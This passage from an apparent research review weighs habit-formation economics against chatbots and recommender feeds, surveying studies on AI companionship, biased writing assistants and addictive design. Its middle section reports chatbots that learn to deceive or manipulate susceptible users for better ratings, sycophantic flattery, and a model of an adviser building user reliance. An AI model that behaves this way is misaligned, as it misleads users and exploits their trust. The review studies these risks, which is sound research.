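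Such an experiment would not need a very large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would require about 6,300 in each, and the two groups together would still be less than 2% of the size of the Spotify sample. Keeping people in the experiment for several months may be harder. In the X study, about a fifth of participants dropped out within seven weeks.

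## Do chatbots change what their users want?

Three things may change in a person who talks to a chatbot every day for a month:

- her wish to use the chatbot again
- her wish for human company, or for doing things herself that the chatbot now does for her
- her opinions and tastes on other matters, from the death penalty to jazz

A user's feelings about a chatbot, her opinions and her habits can change separately. She might grow fond of the chatbot and still see her friends as often as before, or pick up its opinions and never use it again.

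A person may also use a chatbot more without any change in taste, because she has come to rely on it. Reliance is the extent to which her actions follow the chatbot's advice or depend on its help. A woman who lets a chatbot draft all her letters relies on it, but she may like writing letters as much as before.

### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to recall an emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned participants, regardless of preference, to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a person, and told them which it was. One experiment used GPT-4o and a second used Claude Opus 4.6. The chatbots and the human listeners had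 the same instructions to be supportive.

Participants then chose whether to talk to an AI or a human stranger the next time they had such an experience. Of the 529 who had talked to a chatbot, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person. The effect appeared both among people who had first wanted an AI and among those who had first wanted a human.

Five minutes with a chatbot does not seem to have drawn people towards chatbots, judging by the number who had chosen the AI before the conversation.

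| Partner in the conversation | Chose the AI before | Chose the AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap arose because people who had talked to a stranger became more willing to talk to strangers. The comparison over time is rough because the later question was about a future experience and used "a human stranger" instead of "another participant". If the new wording alone made people favour humans more, the chatbot's effect was larger than it appears in the table.

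A change in knowledge could explain these results. Conversation partners are experience goods, and people had misjudged both the chatbot and the strangers. They rated the chatbot's emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. They also found strangers 1.2 points less judgmental than expected, and fear of being judged was one of the best predictors of choosing the AI. Someone who learns this may choose differently next time even if she wants the same sympathy and privacy as before.

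Enjoyment of the conversation also varied with people's initial preferences. Those who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation clearly higher than people who talked to a human. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI mostly didn't rate it higher, although the chatbot was equally empathetic towards both groups, according to an automated check. If coming to prefer chatbots makes people enjoy them more, the habit could reinforce itself. But the researchers didn't assign the initial preferences, so people who prefer chatbots may differ in other ways that affect their enjoyment.

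### A month of daily conversations

The short experiments measured people's choices straight after the conversation, when it was fresh in their minds, so Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

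On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference. The table shows the answers of the 981 people in the analysis.

| Conversation topic | Chose a chatbot, day 1 | Chose a chatbot, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
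| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The group that discussed non-personal topics had the same daily routine and hardly changed, so getting used to ChatGPT is not enough to explain the shift. A habit stock that counted only minutes of use would not predict the shift either. The content of the conversations mattered. People who discussed their troubles with ChatGPT may have come to enjoy doing so, or they may have learned that it works better than they had thought.

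People could add the chatbot without dropping anyone, so the fall in the share choosing a human is a separate result. That fall was statistically clear only when the personal group was compared with the non-personal group. In the personal group, 72% still chose a human at the end. The researchers didn't record whom people actually turned to, so the trial shows a change in what people say they would do.

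Dropout is a more serious concern. The analysis includes 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because many left and the researchers excluded those who skipped too many conversations or surveys. The groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose a chatbot. Random assignment would rarely produce such a gap in groups of this size. Perhaps people who disliked telling a chatbot about their private lives left the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the first-day answers, but the people who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

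People whose chatbot more often told them that their feelings made sense were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in this validation was associated with roughly double the odds of that choice. But a person who is warming to a chatbot tells it more about her feelings, which gives it more to validate. Researchers have to vary the validation at random to find out whether it affects the choice.

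### Wanting more and liking less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They found a direction in the internal activity of Meta's model Llama 3.1 that corresponds to this behavior. Adding it makes the model joke, confide and claim to have feelings, while subtracting it makes the model formal and distant. They made five versions, from very cold to very warm, and assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

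The researchers measured liking and wanting separately, on scales from 0 to 100. After each conversation, people rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Each week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, and before and after the month they rated how much they intended to seek AI companionship.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. They rated both about equally helpful throughout.

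Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the warm versions. By the end of the month, people who had used a warm version scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the researchers found no clear effect a month later.

Liking that falls while wanting grows resembles the tolerance in Becker and Murphy's harmful addictions. But the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may reflect the parting more than a built-up craving. The researchers also fixed how often people talked, so nobody could show a stronger want by talking more. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, which was the closest thing to such behaviour.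 The odds of doing so were twice as high as in the single-conversation trial, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That share isn't surprising, because liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so we would expect 28% to show both if the two changes were unrelated. The randomized comparison is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

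After four weeks, the warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. In the jazz example's terms, any harm h from the accumulated stock was too small to detect in that time, at least in the general population.

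The rise in intentions to seek AI companionship is the chatbot result that comes closest to a change in taste. Both groups had talked for similar amounts of time to chatbots they found equally helpful. But one group had used a friendly chatbot and the other a cold one, so their expectations of AI companionship would also differ. The groups differed less, by 2.7 points, on a separate question about reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice.

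A wish for AI companionship may also carry over from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 people who already had AI companions a plain chatbot to talk to once a week. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. This was a change in perception, and the study had no comparison group of people without companions, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from earlier habits.

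### A year on Character.AI

Most users choose how much they talk to a chatbot, and many continue for far longer than a month. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average at the start were still 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later, with other characteristics held constant. Intensive early use also predicted more use for companionship and more sharing of personal matters. Among the 331 people who continued to use chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

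If people who talk to chatbots often in one year also do so the next, habit could explain it, but so could lasting differences between people. A person who was lonely in 2024 and is still lonely in 2025 may talk to a chatbot equally often in both years, even if the first year's conversations had no effect on her.

People who were more engaged with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with others in person, by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of engagement. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company, which lowers well-being. But they measured time with others only at follow-up, so they can't show that anyone's social life had shrunk since the first survey. People may instead have turned to chatbots because they had little company.

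The missing 743 people limit the study further. About 700 of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited participants, and could not be contacted. That is less worrying than if they had refused to answer questions about chatbots. But the second survey under-represents intensive users and people with higher well-being, who were less likely to return.

The missing users matter most when estimating how many people stop. Of the 439 who returned, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped. Among all the original users, the share could be from 9%, if everyone missing had carried on, to 72%, if everyone missing had stopped.

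Zhang and colleagues statistically adjusted their results for each person's estimated chance of returning to the study. The adjustment relies heavily on how many tasks people had completed on Prolific, a strong predictor of returning. It works best if this number is otherwise unrelated to chatbots or social life, but people who spend many hours on online surveys may also spend fewer with friends. The panel is reasonable evidence that heavy use often lasts among the people who could be reached, but weak evidence that the chatbot made it last or replaced human company.

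### Opinions picked up while writing

Writing assistants can change users' views on subjects unrelated to chatbots. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some used an assistant whose suggestions for finishing their sentences always favoured one side.

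Afterwards, people who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, and about three-quarters of users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

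The suggestions contained arguments, such as that the death penalty violates the American constitution, so some of the shift may come from information. But the suggestions had less influence when the researchers showed them to people as ordinary text, so seeing them while writing added to the effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing about social media with a similar assistant, offers an explanation. Writers began to judge and develop the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for ideas. Someone who spends their writing time developing one side's arguments thinks less about the other side's.

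These are changes of opinion rather than taste, and the researchers measured them soon after people finished writing. The changes may fade within days, or people may remember the essay's view as their own and repeat it.

Text that people publish with an AI assistant's help is a poorer guide to their opinions than a questionnaire. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals as a rating, in bullet points or as a paragraph. An AI model wrote a new paragraph from each response, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, usually very slightly. Some may have thought the paragraph was accurate, and others may not have bothered to change it. Anyone who treats the finished texts as a kind of revealed preference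 could mistake the model's emphasis for the writer's.

The editing rate also shows how little effort people make when they already have a draft, but not whether they have lost the wish to write. To find out, researchers could have one group write with an assistant and another without one for some months, then offer both groups a paid essay task that they could do alone or with help for a small fee.

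### How training on approval can favour flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot who was right. One answer sides with her and another suggests that she apologise. If users give a thumbs-up to the first answer 70% of the time and to the second 50%, training on those ratings will teach the chatbot to take the user's side, even if nobody at the company intends it.

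*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all conversations could easily miss the problem. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

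The users in that study were programs, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered real users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Small user tests before the release had looked favourable, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

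Flattery can also affect how people treat one another. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with flattering or less flattering chatbots. Those who got the flattering version became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so choosing between the versions by user ratings would have favored the flattering one.

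Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the timing of ratings matters too. Developers usually collect ratings of single interactions, which favored the warm versions by 11 points. Ratings collected after a month would have favored them by only 4. The researchers also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on short-term approval may have contributed to this rise, but companies may also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose.

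Flattering a user raises a chatbot's next rating even if the user never returns. But making users dependent on the chatbot is rewarded only if training also counts later conversations, or if the company keeps the versions whose users come back most. The same is true of recommenders.

### When the adviser builds the stock

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out when a chatbot that can only give advice would gain from making its user dependent. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, and it is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone, though she still wants to go to the same places.

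Let R be the share of the time that the user does what the chatbot advises. It changes from one round to the next by the rule

R(t+1) = (1 − d)·R(t) + η·(1 − R(t))

where d is the fraction of reliance that fades and η is how strongly the chatbot's latest message builds it. The rule resembles the one for a habit stock, and Oberman cites Becker and Murphy as an earlier treatment of how reliance grows with use. But their stock grows with the amount that the person chooses to consume. In Oberman's model, it grows according to what kind of message the chatbot sends. Two people who ask equally often can end up with very different levels of reliance.

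The chatbot also replaces the user as the one planning ahead. In the calculation below, Oberman's user doesn't account for her growing reliance, while the chatbot's training rewards it for considering future rounds.

Each round, the chatbot either gives the most helpful answer or sends a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. Its reward is the user's approval, and Oberman assumes that the user approves of the same answer more when she relies on the chatbot more. In his numerical example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units in that round. If the user doesn't yet rely on the chatbot, the message raises her reliance, R, by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before.

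A reliance-building message involves an initial loss, which the chatbot has to make up before the session ends and its influence returns to zero. In a session of 15 rounds, sending one in the first round produces a gain of 0.097 units over the next 14. That is less than the loss, so the best policy is always to answer helpfully. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102 units, and building reliance becomes worthwhile. If the relationship never ended, the chatbot would use its first 64 messages to build reliance, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time, and then always answer helpfully.

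Fading matters here as it does in the habit model. If 5% of reliance faded each round, building any would not be worthwhile in this example, however long the relationship lasted. The rate of fading is therefore worth measuring, but the experiments on chatbots don't yet provide an estimate.

Oberman concludes that checking before release that no single message has much influence helps little, because the influence of later messages depends on how much reliance earlier ones have built. Oberman also concludes that short sessions can remove the incentive to build reliance if reliance falls back to a low level between sessions, and that a fixed limit on influence reduces what the user can lose in future but doesn't remove the incentive. Neither measure undoes decisions the user has already made on bad advice.

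The model covers only reliance. Oberman leaves changes in what the user wants to future work, and he omits the loss of skill from lack of practice. Unlike Stigler and Becker's music lover, who gains skill by listening, the driver may lose skill by following directions, even if the assistant has no incentive to keep her dependent.

Experiments support the idea that the kind of message matters. Kirk and colleagues gave everyone the same schedule of conversations, and the warm versions still produced more attachment. In the OpenAI trial, only personal conversations changed people's preferences. But these studies measured feelings and stated choices, and barely examined how often people follow a chatbot's advice.

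The assumption about approval fits the evidence less well. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew more attached to the warm versions over the month but rated them less engaging, and their helpfulness ratings stayed level. If ratings usually follow this pattern, a company that trains only on ratings may gain little from making users more reliant. One that rewards return visits could gain much more, since people can want to come back to a chatbot they enjoy less than they did at first.

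## Where does the comparison with habit-forming goods fail?

Habit models can describe someone who keeps going back to a service she enjoys less than she used to. But Becker and Murphy's model includes only a person and a good, such as cigarettes, and not the seller. A feed or chatbot comes from a company that can change what it supplies as people respond. The table lists six assumptions behind the usual comparison with addiction.

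| Assumption | Cigarettes | A service that maximises engagement |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer chooses the amount | Mostly | She opens the app, but the next item may start by itself |
| The good stays the same | Roughly, from one pack to the next | The content changes with her behaviour |
| The good has a price | Yes | Another minute usually costs only time |
| The consumer knows how the habit builds | In part | In part, and the company may know more than she does |
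| Consumption reveals benefit | Doubtful | Doubtful, and the system learns from consumption |
| Other people's use does not matter | Doubtful | Rarely true of social media |

Some of these assumptions also fit cigarettes badly. In those cases, the problem is with the habit model in general, and comparing a feed to cigarettes may still be fair.

### Choosing the amount

In Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker considers the future consequences of each cigarette before smoking it. But in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) think that people browse more like guests who may finish a nearby bowl of potato chips without deciding to.

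They model a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one automatically. If not, the thoughtful one decides whether to stay. The thoughtful one also decides whether to open the app at all, and it foresees how long the impulsive one will keep her there. Three numbers describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self while she still wants more.
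- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

If each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere, the average number of items in a session, T, and her average net benefit, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers the items she watches after she has had enough. Let v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With p = 0 she watches 5 items and gains 10. With p = 0.9 she watches 14 items and gains only 1, because each of the nine unwanted items reduces her gain by 1. Once p passes about 0.91, a visit leaves her worse off, so she stops opening the app. As p increases, the company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero.

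Becker and Murphy's model also explains why people quit all at once, but it relies on a habit stock. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, nothing carries over from one session to the next. A heavy user who suddenly deletes her account may therefore have no habit in the economists' sense. She may be quitting because she knows what will happen if she opens the app again.

In the model, whether enforced breaks help the user depends on p. A break is like an item that has no value, never hooks the user and leaves her wanting as much as before. If one item in ten is a break, the session with p = 0.9 shrinks from 14 items to about 10, and her gain rises from 1 to 5.2. When p = 0, the same breaks slightly reduce her gain, from 10 to 9.4.

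Smokers also light up without thinking, so this assumption is doubtful for cigarettes too. Economists can add an impulse to the habit model, as Gruber and Koszegi added present bias. But for a feed, p depends on which videos the company selects. In Oberman's model of an AI adviser, the supplier's messages likewise determine how fast reliance grows.

### A good that its seller can redesign

Cigarette makers also designed their product and could adjust the nicotine in it. A habit model can include such a seller. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model a person who decides which services to join, uses each for a while and acquires a habit. After that, a given number of hours on a service is worth only as much to her as fewer hours would have been without the habit. The reduction is larger the more addictive the company chose to make the service.

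Raising d makes the service worth less to her overall but makes an extra minute there worth more. She therefore prefers to join less addictive services, but among those she has joined, she spends more time on the more addictive ones. Ichihashi and Kim assume that her long-run self decides which services to join, knowing that her short-run selves will decide how to divide her time among them.

Suppose she has two hours each evening, has nothing better to do with them, and values spending a hours on a service at 1 − e^(−(a − d)). This formula, one of those Ichihashi and Kim use, gives the following results.

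| Services available | Addictiveness, d | Her total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One free service | 0 | 0.86 |
| Two free competing services | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Two free services with d held at zero | 0 | 1.26 |

A single service gains nothing from being addictive, since the user already spends both hours there. Two rivals can take time from each other by becoming more addictive (raising d). They stop at d = 0.51, where she would be equally well off using only one of them. If either service raised d further, she would drop it. In this case she would be better off with a monopoly, and better still with two harmless services.

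The result reverses when she has plenty of free time. A monopolist then raises d to fill more of her day, up to the point where she would rather not join, while competing services risk losing her to a rival. Competition is therefore most likely to do harm when people have little free time left, or when many services compete for it.

Ichihashi and Kim also examine a limit on total screen time. It can remove a monopolist's incentive to make its service addictive, but rivals would still compete for whatever time the law allowed. A separate limit for each service could prevent this. If addictive features are expensive enough to build, all the companies would earn more under a common cap on addictiveness (d), so they might welcome one.

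Ichihashi and Kim's model is the best case for keeping the comparison with addiction, since it begins with a habit model and adds a strategic seller. But the company in it chooses how addictive its service is, d, only once, and the consumer sees that choice before she joins. A feed can change for each user after every response. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party host who could engineer potato chips precisely enough to maximise how many each guest eats. A restaurant also chooses what to serve, but it knows what is in its food and invents dishes fairly slowly. A platform chooses from an enormous and growing supply of content and seldom observes how much good any of it does.

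A changing product also makes it unclear what to count in the habit stock. Bronnenberg and colleagues could speak of a stock of experience with a coffee brand because the coffee changed little for decades. Suppose a person watches jazz clips in spring and spends the same amount of time watching football in autumn. Their habit is steady if we count minutes, but if we keep a separate stock for each subject, their taste for jazz has faded and their taste for football has grown, perhaps because the recommender switched what it showed them.

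Extra stocks are easy to add to the model, but the recommender is harder because it and the viewer keep responding to each other. A single number d, fixed in advance, can't represent this interaction. We would have to solve for the viewer's and the recommender's behaviour together, as in the models of recommenders that learn from tastes they helped to form.

### Paying with time

Most feeds charge nothing for another minute, but this weakens the comparison less than one might expect, because the full price in Becker and Murphy's model can include the value of time, like W in the example above. The payments in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment also created a money price, and people responded to it much as buyers respond to other prices.

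A service funded by advertising earns more when people watch more, just as a tobacco company earns more when people smoke more. A subscription service differs because its fee stays the same however much the subscriber watches.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, services funded by a joining fee choose zero addictiveness, because people will pay more for a better service. They give Netflix and YouTube Premium as examples of services not funded by advertising. The user may still prefer the free, addictive services. In the example, two fee-based services would each charge 0.40, leaving her with a payoff of 0.47, compared with 0.77 when both are free.

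The reason is that each service can charge as much as she would lose by giving it up. When neither is addictive, a second hour on the same service adds little, so she loses a lot by dropping one. Making both addictive raises the value of that second hour, so she can more easily do without one, and each has to charge less to keep her. Ichihashi and Kim prove this for people whose total time online is fixed, and it need not hold for people who would spend some of that time offline instead.

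A subscription service also loses users who get bored, so it has a reason to care about more than the next click. But the result of zero addictiveness assumes that people pay the fee before any habit forms. Monthly subscribers decide again after using the service for some time. A subscriber who would miss it badly may renew even if the habit has made her worse off, so a company that depends on renewals could still profit from addictiveness.

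People also differ in how they react to addictive design. Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, models a free service that earns money from attention and a rival that charges a fee and avoids addictive features. In the model, some people use the free service more as it becomes more addictive, while others use it less or leave. Suppose the two services offer equally good content, the rival charges 1, and 30% of people are drawn to addictive design. In one version of his formula, raising the free service's addictiveness from 4 to 8 reduces its share of users from 55% to 42.5%. The free service may still earn more, because the users who stay are worth more to advertisers.

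The fee-charging service can therefore find customers, but Bhargava finds that it struggles when people value a service for the other people on it, since few want to pay to join an empty network. He proposes taxing the free service on engagement and using the money to lower the fee-charging service's prices.

All of this needs extra terms for time, fees and advertising income, but the consumer can remain the one in the habit model.

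### When the company knows more than the user

Becker and Murphy assume that a consumer understands how her habit will build. Economists have already relaxed this assumption to model people who don't foresee their own lapses, so the model can allow for consumers who partly misunderstand themselves.

A platform may have a different advantage, because it has watched many similar people react to the same product. In *A model of behavioral manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when a user doesn't realise this. Each product in their model is good or bad, and the user learns which by consuming it. The user eventually notices if a product is bad, but glossiness can delay this. A product is glossy if something makes it seem better than it is for a while, such as an attractive appearance or a drawback that only shows up later.

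Suppose half of all products are good and half of the bad ones are glossy. In this model, no good product is glossy. A user who picks at random gets a good product half the time. A platform that can recognise gloss could raise her chance to two-thirds by steering her away from glossy products. But it could also steer her towards one, which is certain to be bad. As long as no bad news arrives, she grows more confident in the product and will pay more for it.

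Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's extra knowledge benefits users when gloss is short-lived and harms them when it is long-lived. Suppose a user takes a week on average to discover that a product without gloss is bad. If gloss lasts a day on average, she takes only eight days to discover that a glossy product is bad, so there is little profit in promoting it. If gloss lasts a year, the platform can sell her a bad product for more than a year.

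The harm is worse when the platform has more products. In the example, one product in four is glossy, so the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. The published version of the paper, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), keeps these results.

The user in this model makes only one mistake: she ignores what the recommendation reveals about the platform's motives. She may understand her own habits perfectly. Her tastes don't change, so in the terms used for the jazz listener, the platform has changed her knowledge by letting her acquire a false belief. We can't tell from the theory how common long-lasting gloss is. A user can recognize a dull video in seconds, but she might need weeks to judge a chatbot that offers friendship. The shrinking lead of the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial is consistent with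 a gloss that fades slowly, but also with boredom.

Tobacco companies also knew more than smokers about the dangers of smoking, but they did not know which cigarette would tempt a particular smoker on a bad evening. A model of a seller who knows this about each customer has to track what the seller and the user each believe and how each responds to the other, so changing the consumer's utility function is not enough.

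### Engagement and benefit

If people always chose what was best for them over a lifetime, as Becker and Murphy assume, more use would usually be a sign of more benefit, and a company could justifiably try to raise engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company that wants only to benefit its users, but can observe only how long they stay, can still harm them.

In the example with p = 0, a session lasts 5 items and the user gains 10. Suppose a new version of the feed doubles the session to 10 items. If it shows things she stays interested in for longer, raising q to 0.9, her gain also doubles, to 20. If it instead raises p to 0.83, her gain falls to 5. The company can't tell from session lengths which has happened.

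Kleinberg and colleagues show that in their model the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may keep people interested for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide to benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

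Making clips more moreish can raise both engagement and the user's gain, up to a point. If clips that hook people are also more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + p, her gain peaks at 11.5 when p is about 0.55, compared with 10 when nothing hooks her. A company that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.94, where she gains nothing.

Companies could look for this point with surveys. If the satisfaction users report right after a session rises with session length up to some point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The amount of time people regret is a less useful target, because someone who never opens the app regrets nothing, even if a short visit would have done her good.

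Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at what a recommender should show a person with conflicting wants. Every option has some enrichment, which is its long-term value to her, and some temptation. She picks the option with the highest score, where

score = λ·enrichment + (1 − λ)·temptation

and λ is the weight she gives to long-term value. The numbers below are invented.

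| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Travel series | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Prank clips | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| A different app | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |

If the recommender offers only the documentary, she leaves for the other app and gets an enrichment of 2. If it offers the travel series, she watches that and gets 5. If it then adds the prank clips, she watches those instead and gets 1. An extra option can therefore leave her worse off, which could never happen to Stigler and Becker's consumer. A service can't improve her evenings just by ranking worthy programmes first, because it competes with whatever else is on her phone.

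Anwar and colleagues prove that a fully informed recommender should choose, in each round, the item that gives the most enrichment after accounting for what the user might do instead, so it doesn't need to plan ahead. But the proof assumes that the user's tastes are fixed. If watching pranks today made them more tempting tomorrow, the best item for tonight might be a poor choice for the month.

A real recommender would have to estimate enrichment. Anwar and colleagues estimate it from ratings, assuming that people think more about long-term value when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations, some based on MovieLens data, their method gave users more enrichment than systems that treat choices as a direct record of what people value. They did not test it on users of a live service. Displayed predictions and flattery can distort ratings too.

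For cigarettes as well as feeds, how much people use a product can differ from how much they benefit from it. This gap is more serious for a feed because the system treats use as evidence of what to supply next, like a host who refills a guest's bowl because he mistakes eating for enjoyment. A model of habit formation can represent the consumer's conflicting wants with one more term, but to represent the refilling it must include a supplier that draws conclusions from her behaviour and acts on them.

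### Using a service because others do

People often smoke and drink more around others who do, so other people's use matters for ordinary addictive goods too. *Addiction to a Network* (Gilo, Porat and Tsodikovich, 2023) extends the rational addiction model to a person whose friends also have a habit stock. The friends' stock harms her directly, for example through envy or second-hand smoke. It also makes other activities less attractive, as when a soft drink is less enjoyable because everyone else at the bar is drinking beer.

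The myopic jazz listener shows how this changes use. When w = 0.25 and half the stock fades each week, she settles at two hours. Now suppose that her hours also depend on N, the average stock of her friends:

C = 1 + wS + kN

With k = 0.15 and friends like her, everyone settles at five hours. Her own habit is no stronger than before. But we can't tell from her play count whether her friends have made jazz more enjoyable or everything else less enjoyable. She gains from their listening in the first case but may lose in the second.

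Gilo and colleagues show that even rational people who know all the risks can end up with a harmful addiction in this way. If everyone starts with little or no habit, the group may end up with nobody using the product, which is best for the group, or with everybody using it. This gives a rational person a reason, which Becker and Murphy's smoker lacks, to want outside help. For example, a teenager might sensibly wish that someone would stop her friends from drinking.

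More friends don't always mean more use. If each addition to the friends' stock harms a user much more than the last, she may cut back to protect herself. Gilo and colleagues doubt that social media works like this, because companies try hard to enlarge people's networks and would lose money if larger networks reduced use. That argument is suggestive at best, since a company could profit from its new members even if the old ones cut back a little.

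Quitting social media on one's own may not solve the problem. A person who deletes Instagram still has friends who use it, and misses out on what they post there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, account for this loss when they estimate what TikTok and Instagram are worth to college students.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student rates her life at 0 if nobody uses TikTok, at −5 if she and everyone else use it, and at −25 if everyone but her uses it. We would have to pay her the equivalent of 20 units to leave on her own. The standard measure of consumer benefit holds other people's use fixed, so it would count those 20 units as the value of TikTok to her. Yet she would be 5 units better off if TikTok did not exist.

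In experiments with real incentives, Bursztyn and colleagues found that students' welfare from both services was positive by the standard measure but negative once they counted the harm to people who stay off the platforms. They call this a product market trap because active users would prefer the product not to exist. The participants were college students, whose friends are unusually likely to use the same services, so the trap may be weaker for other people.

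This kind of trap can arise without habit, present bias or false beliefs. It also limits what we can learn from individual choices. When people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut their phone use, most of their friends presumably did not. The experiment could therefore measure what people wanted to do about their own use given everyone else's, but not how much they would have paid for everyone to stop.

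Ichihashi and Kim find that if each person could choose in advance how much of her time services could take, nobody would choose a strict limit, because one person's limit doesn't change how addictive companies make their products. People might still gain as a group if everyone had a strict limit.

### Extra terms or a different model?

A change to the habit model is just an extra term if the consumer can still take everything around her as given when she makes a choice. The value of time, an impulse to continue, her friends' past use, a mistaken forecast of her own habits, and an addictive design that the company chooses before she joins all meet this condition. Each of them also matters for cigarettes, alcohol or gambling, so we can learn something about feeds from research on those goods.

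A supplier that adjusts to each user as it learns about her fails the test. What she watches tonight changes what it offers tomorrow, and it may know which offers will mislead her. A model of this case needs two decision-makers, each with its own information. For the collective trap, a habit model that includes the effect of friends can predict how much each person will use a service, but to judge whether the service benefits them, we have to compare the current world with one where nobody has it.

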